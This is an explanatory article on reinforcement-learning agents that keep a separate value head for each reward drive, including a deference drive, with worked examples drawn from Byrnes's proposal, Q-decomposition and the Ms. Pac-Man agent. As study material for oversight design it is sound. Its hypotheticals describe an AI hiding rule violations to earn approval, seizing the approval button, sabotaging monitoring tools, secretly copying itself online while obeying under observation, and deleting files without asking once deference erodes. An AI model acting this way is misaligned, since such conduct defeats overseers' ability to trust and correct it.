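# Separate value heads for each innate drive instead of one merged critic

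## Value functions, critics and what it means to keep drives separate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as the change in a video game's score or a point for a successful grasp by a robot arm. Designers often build this number from several sources. A household robot might get reward for finishing a chore, a little for entering rooms it has not yet mapped, and some for stopping when a person tells it to. Each built-in source of reward is called a drive, and the reward that comes from it is a reward component.

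Such an agent has to predict how much future reward its actions will bring. It can learn one prediction for the total, or learn a separate prediction for each drive and combine them only when it picks an action. Researchers have built agents with separate predictions since at least 2003, mostly to speed up learning or to make decisions easier to explain. The design matters for AI safety when one of the drives is deference, which rewards the agent for accepting human correction, approval requirements and shutdown. If predictions about deference are kept separate, a person may be able to see when other drives are starting to outweigh it, and perhaps prevent that.

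### Reward now and reward later

At each step, the agent is in a situation, called its state s. It takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy is the part that proposes or selects actions. An action that brings no reward now may lead to large rewards later, so the agent needs to estimate long-run reward. A value function V(s) predicts the total reward from state s onward if the agent keeps following its policy. Later rewards count for less in this total because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. The related function Q(s, a) predicts the total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

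The agent can learn these predictions without waiting to see how everything turns out. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard rule, temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent compares its old estimate of a state's value with a slightly better informed one, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. It then moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way toward the new one. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the new state has value 6, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the error is 1.4 and the agent raises its old estimate to 5 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 5.14.

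The critic is the part of an agent that learns a value function. Some agents use the critic to choose actions directly, computing Q for every available action and taking the one with the highest value. Others have a second network for the policy, called the actor, and use the critic to train it.

### One critic with several outputs

A merged critic has a single output and learns from the sum of all reward components. The alternative is a critic with several outputs, called value heads, each of which learns to predict one component. The heads usually share a trunk, a stack of network layers that turns raw input such as camera pixels into features. An arbiter is a rule that combines the heads' values to choose an action, and the simplest one adds them up.

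Each head k follows the same learning rule with its own reward component. For action values it reads

Qₖ(s, a) ← Qₖ(s, a) + η[rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a)]

where a′ is the action that the whole agent actually takes next. The earlier numbers could come apart like this. A task head starts at 3 and a deference head at 2. The reward of 1 came entirely from deference, and the values at the next step are 5 for task and 1 for deference. The task error is then 0 + 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, and the deference error is 1 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.1. The errors still add up to 1.4 and the new values, 3.15 and 1.99, still add up to 5.14. But a reader of the two heads learns that the agent's prospects for the task have improved while its prospects for deference have slipped a little, and the merged number hides this.

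The agreement is no accident. For any fixed policy π, if the total reward is a weighted sum of components, then

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

where every Q is an on-policy value, meaning that it assumes the agent will go on acting as it actually does, under all its drives. In any single future the agent might live through, the total reward is the weighted sum of what each drive contributes, and averaging over possible futures preserves sums. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the identity and build a diagnostic method on it. It needs the same discount in every head. It also fails if each head assumes that its own drive will control all later actions, a problem that Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and van Seijen, Fatemi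 and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, both met.

An agent that adds up accurate value heads therefore makes the same choices as an agent with an accurate merged critic. Separating the heads changes what a person can read and edit, but does not by itself give deference any extra weight.

### An agent that may ask first

Suppose a software agent has a critic with three heads. The agent has found a way to finish a job, but it would involve deleting a colleague's files. The agent can ask its supervisor first or go ahead.

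| | Task | Curiosity | Deference | Total | Total without deference head | Total with task values doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| Go ahead | 7 | 2 | −2 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

The agent asks because asking totals 8 and the alternative totals 7. A merged critic would produce the same totals and the same choice, but would not show why. The separate heads show that asking lowers task value by 3 points and curiosity by 1, and raises deference by 5. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed explaining decisions through such trade-offs, and looked for the smallest set of reasons sufficient to account for a choice. Here, deference alone is sufficient. However, the margin is only one point, and a supervisor who saw only that the agent asked would not know that.

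Either of two edits reverses the choice. Removing the deference head changes the totals to 5 and 9. Keeping the head but doubling the task values changes them to 12 and 14, leaving deference unchanged. Either edit takes effect immediately, whereas with a merged critic an engineer would have to change the reward and wait for the critic to relearn. However, the edited totals are still predictions about the old agent, which would have kept asking in later steps. Once the agent starts to behave differently, every head has to learn new values.

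Separate heads also let an arbiter do more than add the drives' values. Under a lexicographic priority, a lower drive counts only between options that are equal on every higher drive. If deference ranks highest, the agent asks however large the task values grow, because asking has a deference value of 3 and the alternative has −2. A veto on any action with a deference value below zero would have the same result. Such rules cannot work from the totals 8 and 7 alone. Separate heads display the deference value, but protecting deference requires such an arbiter or depends on how the critic learns.

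### What the identity leaves out

The identity applies to exact values, but learned values contain errors, and with a shared trunk the two ways of training treat those errors differently. Suppose the network predicts 5 for task and 2 for deference when the agent asks first, and the correct values are 4 and 3. The total is still correct, so training on the total changes nothing, while training on each component changes the trunk to reduce the error of 1 in each head. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) compares these two kinds of training on the same four-output critic. It identifies such cancelling errors as one way that component training alters shared features without adding information relevant to the decision. Its explanation for possible harm, that noisy components pull the features toward unstable patterns, is a hypothesis.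 The rewards were financial and included no deference drive.

Training only the sum of a critic's outputs also makes them harder to interpret, because nothing ties the output labelled "deference" to deference. If the target sum is 7, outputs of 4 and 3 fit as well as 5 and 2, or 100 and −93. Separate outputs are useful as value heads only if each has its own training target.

### Four degrees of separation

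Designers can keep drives separate to different extents. At a minimum, they can keep the reward signals separate by recording each component before adding them up for a merged critic. These records show how much deference reward the agent has received, but not how much it expects from its next action.

Separate heads on one trunk provide that expectation. This design is common in current robotics. The critic in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026), for example, has a task head and a grasp head on a shared trunk, each with its own reward component and learning target. The main argument for sharing a trunk is that the heads don't each have to learn the same features. *VaDar* (2026), which describes a method for agents with many subgoals, points out that features learned for predicting one subgoal are available to all the others. A deference head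 might well benefit, since recognizing that a person is objecting requires much the same vision and language processing as any other task. The drawback is that training on the other drives can change the shared features.

Separate networks remove that channel. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) compared four value networks with four heads on one trunk across 57 Atari games. The networks were only partly isolated, because each could use its predecessor's features, though a block on the training signal kept it from changing them. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, the separate networks reached a mean final score of 1.065, against 1.029 for a shared trunk enlarged to the same number of weights. The gap is modest, and the four values differed in their discount rather than their drive, so this is only indirect evidence about deference. It does suggest that separation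 need not reduce performance. The four networks added about 12% to training time over a single network, but the increase would be far larger for a robot or a language model, where running the network takes most of the computation.

All these designs can still feed a single policy. The most complete separation gives each drive its own policy, with an arbiter that decides which one acts. The arbiter may then have less information than in the other designs. If the task policy selects going ahead and the deference policy selects asking, the arbiter can't tell how much either choice matters. Largely for this reason, Russell and Zimdars had each subagent report a value for every possible action.

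### Where deference can wear away

Erosion means that the deference drive loses influence over what the agent does because of further learning. It can begin in four places: the deference head's training signal, the relative scale of the heads, the features in the trunk, and a policy whose choices no longer depend on the heads.

The training signal is the most direct of these. A deference head learns from the deference reward that the agent actually receives. If supervisors grow tired of questions and stop rewarding them, the deference value of asking may fall from 3 to 1, and the agent goes ahead because the total value of doing so is now 7, against 6 for asking. The deference head is still predicting its reward with perfect accuracy. Other drives can also change the head's values without changing its reward function, because on-policy values depend on what the agent will do next. If the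 agent has come to ask and then ignore the answer, asking will earn less deference reward, and the deference head will learn a lower value for it.

The relative scale of the drives can change, as in the example of the doubled task values, without an engineer editing anything. An agent that becomes more skilled at its task can expect more task reward from every situation, and the gap in task value between its options may widen too. A deference value that was once large enough to change which option the agent chose may then be too small to do so.

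### Gradient conflict in the trunk

Explaining erosion in the trunk requires the idea of conflicting gradients. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, and the gradient of a head's error gives the direction of each step. When two heads share a trunk, each head's error gives its own direction for the same weights. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which means their inner product is negative. The inner product is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

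Suppose a trunk has only two weights, and the step that would most help the deference head is (−1, 2), while the one that would most help the task head is (2, −1). Their inner product is −2 − 2 = −4, so either step alone would harm the other head. The combined step, (1, 1), has an inner product of 1 with each, so it improves both heads. If the task head's step were three times as large, (6, −3), the combined step would be (5, −1). Its inner product with the deference step would be −7, so the deference head would get worse while the task head improved.

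Yu and colleagues likewise hold that conflict is harmless on its own. They attribute the damage to conflict combined with one gradient being much larger than the other and a sharply curved error surface. A step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than expected from the gradients. Their remedy removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) applies this correction only to the lower-priority objective. If deference ranked above the task, the task gradient would change from (6, −3) to (3.6, 1.8), and following it would not change the deference head's error, to a first approximation.

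The size of the values matters so much because larger values produce larger gradients. In a simplified model of shared features, Che and colleagues show that a head's influence on those features grows with the square of the values it predicts. A factor that shrinks as the discount nears 1 offsets only part of this growth. The head with the longest horizon therefore dominates, because its values are largest, unless designers block its gradient. When Che and colleagues removed the block in their Atari agent, its final score fell by about 0.10. Drives should behave the same way, so doubling the task rewards would quadruple the task head's influence on the trunk, in addition to its effect in the arbiter.

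A larger trunk eases the problem. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, trained pairs of simple classification tasks on one small hidden layer. With two hidden units, some pairs reached 100% accuracy on one task but about 74% on the other. With six units, nearly every pair reached 100% on both. These fixed tasks with labelled answers are easier to learn than drives whose targets shift as the agent learns, so I would not infer a safe trunk size from these results.

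### A policy that no longer depends on the heads

An agent with a separate actor may use its critic only to train the actor, which then picks actions without it. Deleting the deference head from such an agent does not change its behavior until training resumes.

Even during training, the critic's role can be small. In a common family of methods, the critic only supplies a baseline, and the actor makes an action more likely when the reward that followed it exceeds the baseline and less likely when the reward falls short. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, studied what happens when one merged value serves as the baseline for several environments. In one of their examples, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in an easy environment, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. If the agent tries all three about equally often, the merged value is about 0.55. The best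 action in the hard environment earns only 0.4, so it becomes less likely, while the worst action in the easy environment earns 0.8 and becomes more likely.

A critic with one head per environment avoids these misplaced updates. In Liu and colleagues' tests on 16 video games, it raised the aggregate score on unseen levels by 40.8%. In their simple model, though, merged and separate baselines eventually lead to the same policy, because a baseline that ignores the action does not change the average update. Heads used as baselines help the actor learn whatever the total reward favours, so if the total comes to favour going ahead, an accurate deference head will not stop the actor.

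An arbiter that reads the heads when it chooses an action restores the connection, but only for actions the actor proposes. If the actor stops proposing "ask first", the arbiter never compares 8 with 7.

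## Steven Byrnes's proposal of many value outputs and one policy

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposed an agent in which a single policy suggests actions and a critic with many value heads judges them. Byrnes presented this as brainstorming and ran no experiments. He intended the proposal for future developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The rewards he had in mind included some for following spoken commands and for other kinds of human feedback. These come close to a deference drive, though the proposal does not discuss a reward for accepting shutdown.

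### How the design works

Byrnes's agent chooses among thoughts. A thought can be a plan, an action or an idea about how to think, and the agent pursues it if its value is higher than that of the alternatives. Reward has two jobs in such an agent. It trains the value function, which compares thoughts, and it trains the policy, which determines what thoughts come up at all. Both jobs seem to need a single number, since the agent has to rank its options and a thought can only become more or less likely to come up. Byrnes's idea was to keep the reward components apart until the moment the agent needs that number:

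1. The agent receives a list of rewards, r₁ to rₘ, with one entry for each drive.
2. The critic has one value head for each entry, and each head learns from its own prediction error.
3. To compare two thoughts, the agent adds up the values of each one and keeps the thought with the higher total.
4. The agent also adds up the errors and trains the policy on the sum. A positive sum makes the thoughts that were just active more likely to recur, and a negative sum makes them less likely.

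In the earlier example, the errors were 1.5 for task and −0.1 for deference, but the policy receives only their sum, 1.4. It therefore becomes more likely to repeat the thought, even though the thought turned out slightly worse for deference than the agent had expected.

If the values are accurate, the agent behaves just as it would with a merged critic until someone changes how the values are combined. Byrnes estimated, without measuring it, that the overhead would be a few percent for heads on a shared trunk, as opposed to separate networks. Twenty outputs reading from a layer of 1,000 features need 20,000 weights instead of 1,000, a small increase in a network with tens of millions. Byrnes also thought that the critic might learn better, because splitting up the reward gives it a hint about how the reward works.

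Byrnes estimates that giving each drive its own policy would take several times the resources and add little safety. Whether one policy is enough depends on what happens to its habits after an edit.

### Which reward a thought is expected to serve

The proposal's first aim is to make values useful for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system. Suppose an engineer finds that an AGI is thinking about its own thinking. It could be planning to sabotage the tools that monitor it, or it could have found a harmless way to think faster. A merged critic gives the thought a high value in either case, whereas separate heads show which reward the agent expects the thought to bring, even indirectly.

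One of Byrnes's examples is a person who has watched football for years and sees it as part of who they are, but has never noticed that the habit grew because it helped them fit in with friends. A single value for watching the match wouldn't show this, while separate heads might show a small value for the game and a large one for being liked.

However, a head predicts a reward signal, and that prediction doesn't reveal the agent's motive. Suppose an agent's deference reward comes from a supervisor who reads its reports and presses a button to approve them. The agent has broken a rule and can either admit this or hide it. If admitting it usually earns 1 point and hiding it earns 3, an accurate deference head will assign the misleading report a higher value. An engineer who trusted the head's label would conclude that the agent was being deferential. A plan to seize the button and hold it down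 might score highest, even though it would end the supervisor's control.

A merged critic trained on the same reward would have the same fault, so separation isn't the cause. A better reward can help. Suppose the supervisor also runs audits that catch half of all misleading reports, and the agent loses 6 points for each one caught. Hiding the violation is then worth 3 − 3 = 0, and the head scores honesty higher. But the scores depend on how good the agent is at deceiving people. If it improves until the audits catch only a fifth of its misleading reports, hiding is worth 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and again scores higher than honesty.

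Byrnes's later *Reward Function Design* describes a more serious case, an AI in a lab that would secretly copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power there if it could get away with it. Such an AI has good reason to follow instructions while people are watching. Its deference head could always correctly assign high values to this obedience, because obedience does earn the reward.

Low readings are therefore more informative than high ones. If the deference head gives a plan a negative value, the agent expects the plan to bring disapproval, and a person should look at it. A high value does not show whether the agent expects to earn approval honestly. Byrnes's stated aim was only to make the reward system "less than totally useless for interpretability". One commenter pointed out that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, already had extra prediction heads that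 its developers used mostly for diagnostics. Sony AI's work on SAC-D has since reported measurements from value heads.

### Changing motivation at once

The second aim is to let people change what an agent wants without waiting for it to relearn. Byrnes imagines an alien that removes a person's desire to be admired by people they look up to. The person makes a joke and everyone laughs, but the person feels nothing. After a few evenings like this they stop making jokes, and later they may stop seeking out the friends who laughed. They take even longer to give up football, which was only indirectly linked to admiration. Byrnes compares the lost reward to a river split into countless streams, each supporting its own habits. The streams dry up one after another when the river stops.

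Temporal-difference learning has the same delay. Suppose an agent gets its reward at the end of a 100-step task, and designers remove that reward. In the simplest version of the method, the first episode corrects only the value of the last step, the next episode corrects the step before it, and so on. The value at the start of the task takes about 100 episodes to change. Byrnes expected early AGIs to take at least a year to train, so starting again would not be an option, and it would be unsafe to wait while a dangerous motivation slowly faded. He compared the problem to steering a car, whose wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

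With separate heads, engineers can avoid this delay by setting a drive's weight to zero, which removes it from every later comparison. Byrnes also suggested other rules, such as taking the minimum, so that the agent acts only if every component endorses the action.

Commenters pointed out that successor features already do much of this. An agent with successor features learns how much of each feature, such as food collected or distance travelled, it can expect in future. If reward is a weighted sum of those features, the agent can immediately compute values for a new set of weights. The mathematics is the same as for value heads, with features in place of drives.

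Deleting a head does not remove every behavior that its drive encouraged. Suppose engineers delete an agent's reward for gaining resources. Resources also help the agent finish tasks, so the task head still assigns them value, and the agent may keep acquiring them even though the edit worked as intended.

Byrnes accepted that the policy, which changes only through training, would also keep its habits. In the football example, the person would still get the idea of watching the match and might sometimes turn it on without thinking, but the idea would seem unappealing as soon as they considered it. Byrnes argued that this is probably enough for safety, since AGIs are dangerous mainly when they come up with clever new plans, and such planning would almost certainly use the value function.

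This reply is convincing for an agent that evaluates every plan before acting. It doesn't apply to agents that use their critic only in training, and it is weaker for harmful behavior that needs no new plan. An agent that has learned to skip a routine approval step may do so without considering alternatives. The reply also doesn't address the loss of good behavior, since the value comparison can reject a bad suggestion but can't bring back "ask first" once the policy has stopped proposing it.

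One commenter objected that the delay Byrnes described affects only model-free agents, which act on stored values. A model-based agent predicts the consequences of its actions, so it would immediately recognize that social approval no longer brings reward and change its behavior. Psychologists test for this difference in mice by changing the reward at the end of a maze and checking whether a mouse must reach the end several times before it chooses differently. Byrnes partly disagreed, replying that "model-based" and "model-free" each cover many different methods. He also called the question moot because he had come to believe that the brain works much as the proposal describes.

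The objection holds for an agent that simulates every plan to its end and applies the current rewards. But many planners look only a few steps ahead and use a learned value for everything after that. If the planner looks three steps ahead and the deleted reward would have come at step five, the learned value still includes that reward. Separate heads would help this kind of planner.

### A separate head can still forget

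The slow fading that Byrnes wanted engineers to be able to bypass can also happen unintentionally. For example, if the supervisor goes on leave, no one presses the approval button. If the software records each missing press as a reward of zero, the deference head learns to predict no reward for asking.

Take a deference estimate of 1 that depends only on the supervisor's immediate response. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded update removes a tenth of what is left:

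V ← V + 0.1 × (0 − V) = 0.9V

The estimate falls below one half after seven updates and to about 0.12 (0.9²⁰) after 20. It decays at this rate even if the head has its own network and no other drive interferes.

The behavior can change much sooner. The agent that asked before deleting a colleague's files valued asking at 8 and going ahead at 7, and deference supplied 3 of the 8 points. If its requests get no response, those 3 points fall to 2.7, then 2.43, 2.19 and 1.97. After four unanswered requests, asking is worth only 6.97, so the agent deletes the files without asking.

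A merged critic would forget too, but separate heads make the forgetting easier to detect and prevent. Engineers could track the deference head's average output and raise an alarm when it falls. They could also treat a missing response as missing data and pause the head's training until the supervisor returns. Pausing is only a temporary fix, because changes in a shared trunk can alter the head's output, and its predictions become outdated as the agent's behavior changes.

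### Is a vector of values a scalar in disguise?

Before every choice, Byrnes's agent adds up a vector (a list of numbers) to get a scalar (a single number), so a skeptic might say that it has only one objective. Researchers have disagreed about this for years. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Their paper replies to one in which Sutton and three colleagues argue that maximizing a scalar reward is enough to produce general intelligence.

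One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can make the best compromise impossible to reach. Suppose an agent has three possible policies:

| Policy | Task | Deference | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask about everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask about risky steps | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

With a weight of w on the task and 1 − w on deference, the first two policies score 10w and 10 − 10w. One of these is always at least 5, while the third policy always scores 4, so no weighted sum will select it. Byrnes's default rule is a sum, so it has the same limitation. The alternative of taking each policy's minimum score and picking the policy with the highest minimum would select the third policy.

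A designer can build such a rule into a scalar reward, but Vamplew and colleagues explain why this is awkward. If the rule is to maximize one objective as long as another ends above a threshold, the agent receives no reward until the episode ends and the threshold can be checked, so it learns slowly. The best action may also depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, so the agent needs that information anyway.

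Applying the rule to value heads is a problem because the heads hold averages. Suppose an agent follows "never ask" on half of all days and "ask about everything" on the other half. It averages 5 for the task and 5 for deference, so the minimum of its averages is 5, which beats the 4 for asking about risky steps. But its minimum on any single day is 0. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish these two standards, and argue that an agent that learns from vector rewards can be designed for either. The daily standard is clearly better for deference, since a supervisor would not accept an agent that ignores people every other day, but taking the minimum across ordinary value heads applies the standard based on averages.

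Byrnes asked Ben Smith, who was working with Roland Pihlakas and Robert Klassert on agents with several objectives, whether an agent that uses a function S to combine its values V is just maximizing the single objective S(V). Smith agreed that the method combined values this way and thought the name was partly a matter of semantics. But Smith would not call it single-objective learning, because the agent combines the values when it picks an action, not while it learns. Pihlakas added that the timing affects behavior. Applying a cautious function to each reward, before any averaging, prevents good moments from offsetting bad ones, but it also slows learning.

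Byrnes's reasons for wanting a vector do not depend on the answer. A person can inspect V, and can change S while the agent is running, and neither is possible if the agent only receives a total. Vamplew and colleagues likewise accept that their agent turns its values into a scalar, but they think it matters that this happens inside the agent, after it has learned about each objective.

They also go further than Byrnes, whose agent is left after an edit with one policy trained under the old weights. They favour agents that learn a good policy in advance for every way of weighing the objectives, so that a suitable one is ready when people's preferences change. They acknowledge that learning about several objectives usually takes more computation, and that the amount rises with the number of objectives.

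### The brain as a precedent

In August 2021, Byrnes added a note to the proposal saying that the brain does "more-or-less exactly" what it describes. He based this claim on a model of decision-making that he developed after the original post. If he is right, the design would be practical at the scale of a general intelligence.

In this model, parts of the cortex propose a thought, and other brain areas, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, score it on dozens or hundreds of innate criteria. They predict, for example, whether the plan would call for salivating or cringing, or how much salt the person would eat. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these scores with information about the body, so hunger raises the value of a plan that involves eating. The combined value goes back to the cortex as a dopamine signal, which strengthens or suppresses the thought. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson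 of Neuroscience* summarizes the wider theory as dividing the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the learning subsystem's goals and rewards.

The 2021 proposal resembles Byrnes's model of the brain in having many predictions, one verdict and one process for proposing thoughts, but the two combine predictions differently. In the proposal, the heads predict parts of the reward, and the agent adds them up. In the brain model, most Thought Assessors predict bodily reactions and events, and innate circuits turn these predictions into a verdict by rules that change with the state of the body. Engineers who copied the brain would have to design those rules as well as the heads. Later experiments have tried similar changing priorities in simulated agents with bodily needs.

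Recordings from dopamine neurons offer a partial test of the 2021 design, which needs one combined error to train the policy and a separate error for each value head. These neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like a prediction error. In *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014) gave monkeys choices between rewards that differed in amount, risk and type, including food and liquids. The responses of individual neurons matched the overall value that the monkeys' choices implied, which fits a combined error.

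The evidence for separate errors is weaker. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a small set of recordings from one monkey. The neurons again reflected overall value, but some responded more to signs of food and others to signs of liquid. This fits the idea that the brain also learns a value for each type of reward, but data from one animal cannot settle the question. The result also matters less for Byrnes's later model, in which the Thought Assessors learn from their own correction signals. Neither paper studied anything like deference.

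Even strong evidence that the brain makes separate predictions would show only that the design can work. People mislead others to win their approval, so separate predictions do not prevent the kind of deception that an approval head can reward.

### From storing values to designing rewards

Byrnes's recent work focuses on what the reward should measure. *My AGI safety research* (2025) outlines two "sketchy" plans for aligning AGI, one of which is to figure out how human social instincts work and build something inspired by them into the reward function. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that researchers think too narrowly about what reward functions can look like, and that nobody has a good solution yet.

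A commenter on the same post doubted that any scalar reward could be safe on its own, because a very capable agent would push it to extremes. The commenter listed multi-objective structure among the other things designers could change. The criticism applies by default to Byrnes's 2021 agent, since it maximizes the sum of its heads.

A reward based on the agent's thoughts as well as its behavior might distinguish an honest report from a misleading one where an approval button cannot. This would require a reliable way to read those thoughts during training. In February 2026, Byrnes published a heavily qualified defense of using interpretability this way. The main danger is that training can also reward the agent for thinking in ways that the interpretability tool misses. A deference head trained on such a reward would then predict the tool's reading of the agent's thoughts, which may differ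 from what the agent intends.

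## Q-decomposition and the Ms. Pac-Man agent

Agents that add up several value estimates before each choice are much older than Byrnes's proposal. Russell and Zimdars described one in 2003, and in 2017 van Seijen and colleagues at Microsoft's Maluuba lab used a similar design to beat human scores at Ms. Pac-Man. Neither agent had a deference drive, but work on these designs exposed two faults that could affect any drive under a summing arbiter. Heads can predict a future that the agent will never have, and one head's values can grow until the others no longer affect the choice.

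### Subagents that report values

In Q-decomposition, each drive has a subagent that receives only that drive's reward and learns its own Q function. At every step, the subagents send an arbiter a value for each available action, and the arbiter takes the action with the highest total value. Russell and Zimdars illustrated the design in two domains where an agent had to coordinate several behaviors.

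A subagent can sometimes ignore most of the situation, which makes separate subagents attractive. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a 5-by-5 grid. A merged critic has to learn values for 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. A food subagent needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, which makes 25² = 625 arrangements, and a wolf subagent needs another 625.

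Russell and Zimdars found that the agent reaches the best possible policy for the total reward if every subagent learns by Sarsa. Sarsa is the on-policy rule given earlier for head k, in which a′ is the action that the whole agent takes next. The agent can end up with a worse policy if each subagent uses Q-learning, which replaces that action with the one that is best for the subagent's own drive:

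Qₖ(s, a) ← Qₖ(s, a) + η[rₖ + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a)]

This rule makes sense for an agent with a merged critic, because the agent can take the action its critic rates highest. A subagent lacks that control because the arbiter may choose a different action.

### The cost of assuming sole control

Suppose an agent can enter a room or stay outside. Inside, it can collect a task reward of 1 or a deference reward of 1, but not both. Staying outside brings 0.6 of each. Without discounting, a task head trained by Q-learning values entering at 1, because an agent that cared only about the task would collect the task reward. The deference head also values entering at 1, because an agent that cared only about deference would collect the deference reward. The arbiter adds the two heads' values and gets 2 for entering and 1.2 for staying outside, so the agent enters and receives a total reward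 of 1.

Heads trained by Sarsa learn from what the agent does in the room. If it always takes the task reward, the value of entering is 1 for the task head and 0 for the deference head. If it takes each reward half the time, both values are 0.5. The total is 1 in either case, so the agent stays outside and receives 1.2.

The error arises because Q-learning takes the maximum for each drive separately before the arbiter adds the results. The sum of separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, and the two are equal only when a single action is best for every drive. Sole-control heads therefore overestimate future value, especially where drives conflict. Having the subagents output recommended actions instead of values would not help here, since both would recommend entering.

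A deference head is dangerous if its values are computed as though the agent will obey people later. Suppose the agent that may delete a colleague's files now has task values so large that it will delete them without asking. Its deference head still assigns 3 to asking and −2 to deleting without asking. One step earlier, the agent decides whether to open the colleague's folder, which itself brings no deference reward. With a discount of 0.9, an on-policy deference head assigns opening the folder a value of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. A sole-control head assigns it 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, because a purely deferential agent would ask next.

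A supervisor reading the sole-control head would be reassured when an on-policy head would have shown a warning. The arbiter's choice would also be skewed, because the deference head would add 2.7 points in favor of opening the folder. The head would not assign a negative value to the agent's course of action until the last step, and by then the task values would outweigh it.

The value of 2.7 would be correct if deference controlled the last step. If the arbiter gave deference lexicographic priority over the other drives, the agent would ask, as the sole-control head predicts. Q-learning therefore suits a deference head whose priority the arbiter enforces, but its values are misleading when other drives can outweigh deference.

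### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

Van Seijen and colleagues knew about this problem and accepted it in exchange for faster learning. They pointed out that very different value functions can lead to the same choices, and that some are much easier to learn than others. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) splits the reward so that each component depends on only a few features of the situation, and gives each component a value head. Training minimizes the sum of the heads' squared errors, averaged over the agent's experience:

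L = E[Σₖ (yₖ − Qₖ(s, a))²]

Here yₖ is the target for head k. The team tried two kinds of target, both computed with an earlier copy of the network's weights:

- **Sole control:** yₖ = rₖ + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′), as in Q-learning.
- **Random behavior:** yₖ = rₖ + γ times the average of Qₖ(s′, a′) over all actions a′.

With the random-behavior target, each head predicts how much reward would follow if the agent took action a and then moved at random. All heads then evaluate the same behavior, so their values add up correctly. If the agent in the room example had two equally likely actions inside, the heads would value entering at 0.5 each, and the agent would stay outside. But the agent will not actually move at random after its first action. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised to find that choosing the action with the highest of these values often works well in navigation tasks. One reason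 may be that a random walker is more likely to reach a nearby reward than a distant one, so actions that lead toward nearby rewards still get higher values.

Their first experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each episode. The agent received 1 point per fruit, and the episode ended when it had eaten all five or after 300 steps. The team compared HRA with DQN, which trains a network to predict the total reward. Both used the same network, with 110 inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads with four action values each, and a fixed final layer that combined the heads. DQN learned from the error in the combined output, while HRA learned from the error in each head.

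HRA clearly outperformed DQN. It performed best with the random-behavior target, while DQN performed best with its usual target. When each head was connected only to the agent's position and its own fruit, HRA improved and DQN got worse. Having ten heads did not help DQN, so the difference came from the training signal. HRA also received more information, because it was told which location each reward came from.

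### What the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues tested their agent from the game's fixed start and from random points in games played by a person. They compared it with earlier results and with their own runs of A3C, a standard deep learning agent of the time.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
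|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier AI result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given maps of the objects | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C, given pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

HRA trained on about 150 million frames and A3C on 800 million, but HRA's designers gave it a great deal of help. They extracted the position of every object from the screen and supplied the point value of each kind of object. They added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, which the game's own score does not include. They also split the problem into reaching particular places, so the agent only had to learn how to get from one part of the maze to another. It learned almost 1,800 value functions, each covering about 1,000 states, compared with about 10⁷⁷ states for the whole game. To value a pellet, it looked up the function for the pellet's location and multiplied the result by 10, the pellet's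 score.

The object maps barely changed A3C's score, so they alone do not explain the result. The knowledge about rewards and places probably contributed much more, but A3C had no way to use it, so the table does not isolate the benefit of separate heads. The fruit experiment is better evidence for that benefit.

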